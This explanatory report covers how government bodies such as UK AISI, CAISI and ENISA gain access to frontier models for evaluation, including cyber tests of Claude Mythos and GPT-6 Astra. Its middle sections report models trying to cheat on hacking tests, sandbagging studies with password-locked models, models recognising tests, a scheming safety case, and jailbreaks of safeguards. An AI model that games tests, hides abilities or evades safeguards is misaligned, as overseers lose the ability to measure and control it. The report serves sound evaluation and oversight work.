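# Government access to frontier AI models for evaluation: terms, information sharing and expertise

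## Which government bodies test frontier models, and why they need access

Government access to frontier AI models refers to the arrangements by which public agencies learn about, test or use these models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology. Private companies, most of them American, build these models and control who may run them. An agency that wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid therefore has to ask the company for access, which the company can often refuse.

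An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations resemble exams. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes two in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), one in biology and one in chemistry, each a private set of more than 280 open questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. In other evaluations, an AI agent (a model equipped with tools to carry out multi-step tasks) tries to break into a simulated computer network. Researchers also run trials with people to measure how much a model's help improves the participants' work.

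Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. For some types of malicious request, UK AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass the safeguards of two models released six months apart, but it managed to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Governments therefore have reason to find out what a model could do once its safeguards fail. Testers cannot reliably learn this from the version ordinary customers use, because it may refuse tasks it could complete. Developers frequently give the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

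### Why a company's own results may not be enough

Developers publish test scores with most new models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for not relying on these scores. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, no outsider could verify the results, and the companies' safety research followed no common standard. The government also wanted some tests to be independent of commercial pressure. Finally, it said that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. For example, a company can ask a model about nerve agents but may not know which answers would help someone make one.

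An honestly reported score can still mislead, because it depends on which version of a model the tester used, which test they ran, and how hard they tried. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the first two problems. It reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that some commentators had argued was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation under the same name, and that some of the published comparisons used the earlier, weaker one. Many of the tests were also close to saturated, with both models scoring near the maximum, so the scores could not show how much the models differed in ability.

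Test results depend on the tester's effort because a model rarely shows its full ability at the first attempt. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out that ability. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best available scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and splits up its work) raised the success rate on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over a minimal one. A company that tests with a plain setup can therefore report a low score in good faith, even though a determined attacker could get much better results from the same model.

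Epoch AI answered the Mythos question largely from public evidence and without privileged access, which suggests that governments without access can learn more than they sometimes claim. But part of that evidence existed only because UK AISI had tested the stronger version and published its findings. Access also leaves some questions open. The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, and that it might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities. Testing gives a government a second opinion from people whose salaries do not depend on the product.

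### The bodies and their jobs

Some of the agencies that seek access do research, some regulate, and some defend computer networks.

UK AISI is a research body with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and access to leading models before their release, according to its own description in June 2026. It moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. It has no power to compel companies. Martin Wählisch, a scholar of international relations, points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) that it can identify a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make a company delay a release or submit a model for further tests. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly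 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

CAISI does similar work in the US. It is part of NIST, a measurement agency rather than a regulator, in the Department of Commerce. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, by 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Experts from other parts of the government may take part in the evaluations.

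France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a research and testing network, not a separate legal entity. It brings together four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the digital regulation specialists at PEReN, and the measurement and testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads the network with the Directorate General for Enterprise, according to InDiplomacy.

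The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which established it in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). It supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists its powers to demand information from developers, conduct evaluations, require corrective measures and impose sanctions. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers under their voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and administrators, in six units, one of which deals with AI safety. It could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

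Germany's Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) has been the country's market surveillance authority for the AI Act since 29 July 2026. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it oversees AI systems, including those used in managing workers, in education and in critical infrastructure. A system here is a product, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office oversees the underlying model. BNetzA therefore has little reason of its own to test a frontier model for hacking ability, though Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), launched on 31 August 2026, draws on BNetzA's expertise.

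The remaining two agencies defend networks. Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), protects the federal government's systems and warns companies and the public about threats. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, helps member states and EU institutions do the same kind of work and has no authority over AI developers. By September 2026, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

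These jobs lead to different requests. A research institute wants access to a model before release, preferably to a version without safeguards. A regulator needs evidence that will hold up if the company disputes it. A network defender may care less about a general measure of a model's ability than about getting a list of the flaws the model has found or using it to look for more.

### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

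The British institute dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the UK government called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety. The participating countries agreed that safety was a shared responsibility from early development through to use, and that test results should go, when this could be done safely, to other countries where companies would deploy the models. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same time.

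In August 2024 the US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Later that year the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose mission, according to Wählisch, gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch thinks the American case shows how easily a new government can redirect such a body. An agency charged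 with protecting a national lead also has less reason to help other countries examine its country's best models.

By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but pre-release testing was still mainly a technical arrangement between a few companies and the British and American governments.

### Claude Mythos

That changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at attacking software follows from its skill at writing it. Anthropic stated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash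 any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic decided against a general release. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn vulnerabilities into components of an attack and then assemble them into a complete attack.

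Independent evidence matters here because a company has an interest in describing its product as uniquely powerful. UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. Epoch AI noted in June that the institute had since reported that the version Anthropic supplied to its partners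 completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI found clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was an advance in developing exploits than in finding vulnerabilities. On an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The advance in exploits is also more worrying for a government, because an attacker needs a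 working exploit and not just a known flaw.

The announcement became a diplomatic matter because the affected software is used worldwide, while access to the model was far more limited. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, all American, and more than 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It was also in continuing discussions with US officials. American authorities called in the heads of major banks to warn them, according to heise online's *Anthropic: AI security model only for the USA?*. In Europe, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, expected upheaval in the handling of software flaws and said that this raised "questions of national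 and European security and sovereignty", dpa reported in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

### Being told, testing, and using

"Access" to a model can mean several things, and a government may get one kind without the others. The most limited kind is a briefing, in which the developer describes the model but does not let the government test it. As of 11 April 2026, dpa reported, the BSI's staff had learned something about how Mythos worked from talking to its developers but had not been able to try it. UK AISI could test the model, so it could set its own tasks and publish results that Anthropic had not produced.

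Holding or using a model is different from testing it. The Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. They use it through Anthropic's service or those of large cloud companies, so they don't hold a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent.

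A government can negotiate separately for information about a model and for access to it. In late May 2026, European Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic for more information about Mythos and for the model to be made available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The terms were still open. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one point under negotiation was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, a problem that a briefing would not have raised.

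## What a government can be given: from a briefing to the model's weights

A developer can brief an agency, hand over documents, let it query the released model or a version with fewer safeguards, show it signals from inside the model, let it train the model further, or give it a copy of the weights. With each step the agency can learn more, and a leak can do more damage.

Asking whether a model can attack a company network without human help shows what each step up in access adds. UK AISI tests this on a simulated network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar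 programs function. It gets standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

### Briefings and documents

In a briefing, such as the one the BSI had on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an agency's staff can ask which version of the model completed an attack, how many attempts it needed and whether the network had defenders. They cannot check the answers, so they can report only what the developer believes the model can or cannot do. Little about how a model was built is likely to leak from a briefing, but news of an unrepaired weakness in its safeguards would help attackers.

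Documents let the agency check some of the developer's reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by subject: training data, the settings and tools of the finished product, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Companies can disclose more or less on each. For test results, the minimum is an assurance without supporting detail. OpenAI gave one to METR, a non-profit that tests models, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller disclosure covers methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts.

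Transcripts matter most for the network question. A security expert can follow a successful attack command by command and see whether a person stepped in. The record of a failed run may show that the model lacked a tool rather than the skill. But the company chooses which runs to hand over and the agency cannot repeat them, so a positive answer at this level still depends on the developer's evidence. Transcripts can also leak hazardous details, such as ways around a safeguard. A full account of the training data would help a competitor build a similar model.

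### Queries to the released model

Testers have black-box access when they can send prompts to a model and read its outputs but cannot see how it works inside. If they test the released model, they get the same system as customers, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system, testers need no theory of its inner workings, and the results match how the system would behave in practice.

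This is the first level of access at which an agency can soundly conclude that a model has a capability, because testers can see for themselves whether the released model takes over the simulated network. Safeguards will often block the attempt, but testers can try to get past them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request in the test.

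When the released model fails a test, testers learn very little about what it can do, because it may have refused. Limits on the number of queries can also keep testers from making enough attempts. Any finding about safeguards applies only until the developer changes them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the jailbreak, and UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

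Even with only query access, a recipient can record a model's answers in bulk and use them to train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Queries that pass through the developer's service can also expose an agency's private test questions to the developer.

### Queries to a reduced-safeguard model

Testers ask for a model with reduced safeguards so that they can tell whether a model that doesn't do a task is unable to do it or is refusing. This version may lack the training that makes a model decline harmful requests (called a "helpful-only" model), or it may run without the filters that screen prompts and answers. Testing it also indicates what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them.

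The clearest evidence that a model can hack a network on its own comes from this level of access. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

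That positive result has limits. No security team was watching the network, and none was in the AI Security Institute's April test of Mythos Preview either. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same with the public version.

Someone also has to read the test records before the agency accepts a positive result, because a model that reaches its goal by finding an answer file has not shown that it can attack a network. In another set of UK AISI tests, models had to find hidden strings of text by hacking. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

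Showing that a model can't do a task is much harder than showing that it can. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Repeated failures can reflect bad luck, a small budget, poor tools or an early version of the model. The effect of luck is easy to calculate. A model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

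UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much a model's measured performance depends on its token budget and version. For a set of shorter hacking tasks, the institute used a simple scaffold and allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. This kept results comparable over time but, the institute says, understated what the models could do. On the simulated networks, it expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the version the institute tested first.

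Short deadlines make a negative result even weaker evidence, because in a week testers can mostly just run the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The recipient of a helpful-only model might misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. But as long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch the queries and cut off the account.

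### Internal signals

With grey-box access, testers also see part of what happens inside the model. They may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, or activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Suppose a model gets an attack command wrong a hundred times in a row. Log-probabilities could show that the correct command had a one in five hundred chance, which is enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. Researchers can use activations to build a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect an internal pattern associated with a behavior such as deception.

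Neither signal shows whether a model could complete a 32-step attack, but testers can use them to spot failures that may not be genuine. Sharing them can also reveal trade secrets, because a recipient can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities.

Some private evaluators already receive a lot of access at this level. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies supplied their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They also approved which non-public information METR could publish.

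White-box access covers everything inside the model. Testers can view and alter its internal states and design their own training methods. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights, because testers can work at its offices or through an interface to the model on its servers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

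### Further training and the weights

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, or train it further, can show it examples of a task done correctly and measure how much it improves. A large improvement after very few examples suggests that the model already had the ability. If the model still fails after good training, many attempts and a generous budget, the agency has, for the first time, reasonably sound grounds to conclude that this version could not attack this network under these conditions. A leak of either the examples or the retrained model would be dangerous, because the examples are worked attacks and the retrained model may be better at attacking than the original.

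An agency that holds the weights can do all of this without asking the developer. It can repeat tests indefinitely, run them on a classified network, and keep its questions from the developer. It still won't know what the training data contained unless it also has the documents, and it can't simply read from the weights why the model behaves as it does. If the agency finds nothing, that result is stronger only because it had more time and freedom to look.

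A leak of the weights cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A government can already get the weights of some models, because developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, modify and run. An agency can practise every method on these models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that current ones, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have reached the hacking ability that closed models had four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But AISI cautioned that its comparison could not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are what governments most want to understand.

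### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue one side of the debate in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access can clearly be enough to show that a model has a capability, as the Zero Energy results show. The important disagreement is over whether it can show that a model lacks one. Most of the recent research on this question concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could.

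*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. The red team had defeated the black-box methods by training its sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker. Probes did better, but the honest models' odd habits set off false alarms.

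In a second phase the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagger's full ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models sometimes improved as well. These errors matter less to a government agency testing whether a model can attack a network, since the agency needs to see the ability but does not have to prove that the model was hiding it.

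The method has weaknesses as a way to rule out an ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. Their tests also had clear right answers. Training on different tasks did not work, so an agency would need expert demonstrations of the kind of attack it hoped to rule out. A 32-step intrusion is much harder to demonstrate than an exam answer.

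*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that part of the problem is inherent in judging a model by its behaviour. The proof describes the model and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw. A model that can tell apart at least everything the evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator perceives things, can ignore the finer distinctions and answer exactly as a less perceptive model would. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can tell apart has to answer both in the same way, and the evaluator will notice after trying both. Behavioural tests can therefore expose a faked distinction, but they cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however hard the testers try to draw out the model's ability.

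Mahran's result gives a formal basis for the difference between a yes and a no, but it is narrower than the network question. A model must draw the right distinctions to have a skill, but drawing them is not sufficient. The theorem also concerns what a model could conceal, not how likely any model is to conceal it. Probes don't entirely avoid the problem, because a probe merging two internal states does not prove that the model fails to separate them.

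A model that conceals nothing can also pass a test because the circumstances that bring out a behaviour rarely arise during testing. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that if the circumstances arise with probability ε on each random query, testers need at least ln(1/η)/ε queries to meet them at least once with probability 1 − η. For circumstances that arise once in 10,000 queries, 95% certainty takes about 30,000 queries. Testers can feasibly run that many short questions, but not that many network attacks, which consume up to 100 million tokens each.

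With a good internal probe, the number of samples a tester needs depends on the quality of the probe and the precision the tester wants, not on how rare the circumstances are. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of samples. But Srivastava's white-box tester may also draw on examples from real use, which the black-box tester never sees. Part of the advantage therefore comes from knowing how people use the model, which a developer could disclose in documents.

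*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a problem of circularity. Google DeepMind had used test results to argue that a model lacked the awareness of its own situation needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers reply that a model with even modest awareness of its situation could underperform on those tests, so the results are reliable only if the conclusion is already true. They add that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that black-box testing alone cannot demonstrate this. The sandbagging contest gives no evidence that white-box methods come close to that figure either.

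Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models and so has an interest in wider access, argues that the need for white-box access is becoming more urgent because models can recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. White-box access would let evaluators look for that recognition inside the model and intervene on it. This is a good reason to want white-box tools, but the blue team's false alarms show why a negative verdict should not rest on those tools alone.

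### The Access–Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what could go wrong with each type of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study in May 2026 with support from Google. The authors held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers.

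Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against categories of risk. The study's summary counts six types of access and a later chapter seven, while the matrix has eight rows, with training data and evaluation data listed separately. The seven risk categories are:

- model theft, which includes distillation
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about a company's methods to build a similar model
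- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, meaning stolen logins
- access persistence, when access continues after it should have ended

An eighth column, weaponisation, covers the real-world harm that may follow. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without this type of access. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks combinations the authors consider inapplicable.

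| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
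| Configuration (prompts and settings) | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

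The paper rates the right to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, because a recipient could tamper with the model itself. It rates queries and evaluation data as the least risky overall, though each has a "high" rating in the table. Evaluation results can show attackers which defences failed, so even an agency that receives only documents holds information worth stealing.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from ordinary cybercrime or industrial espionage, not from evaluations.

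The study covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators or law enforcement. Much of it still applies to agencies, because a stolen password or a copied weights file does the same damage whoever lost it. The contractual parts apply less well, because the study assumes that a contract or memorandum governs the access, whereas a regulator may act under a statute. The matrix also doesn't account for recipients that have their own use for a dangerous capability. A government that runs offensive hacking operations might want to keep the model's attack methods, and a developer may reasonably worry about that even if the agency's security is perfect.

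### Why developers withhold deeper access

Companies fear for their trade secrets and their safeguards. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns which attacks get through, and a leak of those findings would help criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Secure arrangements also take up staff with the right experience, and companies may have few of them. Longer tests can delay a release, or the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer describe the product.

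Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised access. They consider grey-box access, which for them includes fine-tuning on the tester's own data, "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in the row they consider riskiest, but that row also covers direct changes to the weights and the removal of safety controls, so the two assessments are closer than they look.

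Still, the disagreement has practical consequences, because an agency needs fine-tuning to conclude reliably that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the retrained model stays on the developer's servers, the agency cannot lose a copy of it. But the agency would have to show the developer its worked examples of attacks, and during the test its staff could use a model they had trained to break into networks.

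## What the voluntary agreements contain and how they are bargained

CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have recorded their voluntary agreements with developers in memoranda of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that these memoranda are not legally binding. The agency has no contract to enforce if a company sends a model late or not at all.

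### How two agreements became five

NIST announced the first two memoranda, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the US institute would test the companies' models and work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies together with its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch that June and shared its results with the US institute, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

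On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships. The new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy programme. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda.

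The full texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can compare only the announcements. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and joint feedback with the British. In 2026 it wrote about national security and the state of international AI competition, and did not mention Britain. The emphasis changed, but what companies must hand over may not have. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the centre's core work was largely unchanged. It also said that every major American frontier developer was taking part, but Meta was not among the five.

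Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed its page about the new agreements, less than a week after the announcement. The link later led to CAISI's general website, which did not include details of the testing arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Removing the page did not itself cancel the agreements, but it made their terms harder to find.

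### The terms one by one

Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from NIST's announcements and from slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March 2026, before the latest agreements. The table covers CAISI's agreements with developers as of early December 2026. In it, "published" means the agency or a company stated the term, and "reported" means journalists relayed it.

| Term | Published or reported | Unknown |
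|---|---|---|
| Which models | Published: "major new models" (2024 memoranda) | Who decides which models are major, and whether models for internal use count |
| How early | Published: before public release | The minimum notice |
| Safeguards | Published: developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards; CAISI may try to jailbreak models | Whether a developer must supply a reduced-safeguard model on request |
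| Where | Published: the agreements support testing in classified settings | Whether any developer has provided a model there |
| By whom | Published: CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Whether a developer can object to a particular agency |
| How long | Nothing | The length of any test |
| Confidentiality | Published: CAISI shares results in confidence. Reported: officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports | Whether a developer can review or block a publication |
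| Effect on release | Published: voluntary product improvements | Whether a developer must wait for the results or respond to them |

The promise of access before release is weaker than it looks, because a company could keep it by sending a model only two days before launch. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but NIST did not disclose how long before launch those took place. A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months, or never sell it, and no public information shows whether CAISI may test it in those cases. Companies can grant such access if they choose, as they did for METR's work with their internal models in early 2026.

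CAISI's memoranda also waive the developers' terms of service, so its staff can jailbreak the models and probe them for security flaws. Developers commonly forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards and may close the accounts of people who try. It is less clear whether the memoranda require developers to provide models with reduced safeguards. NIST says they do so "frequently", which implies that CAISI sometimes goes without.

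The provision for classified settings matters most for evaluating weapons risks. A realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device needs questions and answer keys that the government keeps secret, so it has to run on a system cleared for classified material. If the developer doesn't install its model there, the agency can use only questions it is willing to reveal.

No published term sets how long a test lasts. A separate voluntary scheme under the June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days with models that meet a classified threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House had not released the scheme's framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

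CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards and both sides can improve their test methods. Until June 2026 it also published some of its evaluations. That month Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

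No published document gives CAISI a say over whether a model is released. A developer that receives a bad result can fix the flaw before or after releasing the model, or release it without a fix.

Some voluntary terms set deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the White House published commitments by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each is to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

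### The agencies behind CAISI

Much of the expertise for the most sensitive tests sits outside CAISI. In November 2024 the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI now chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA)
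- ten national laboratories and their parent body, the Department of Energy
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute specialists and technical facilities, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. A developer can therefore deal with one office and have specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and code-breaking examine its model.

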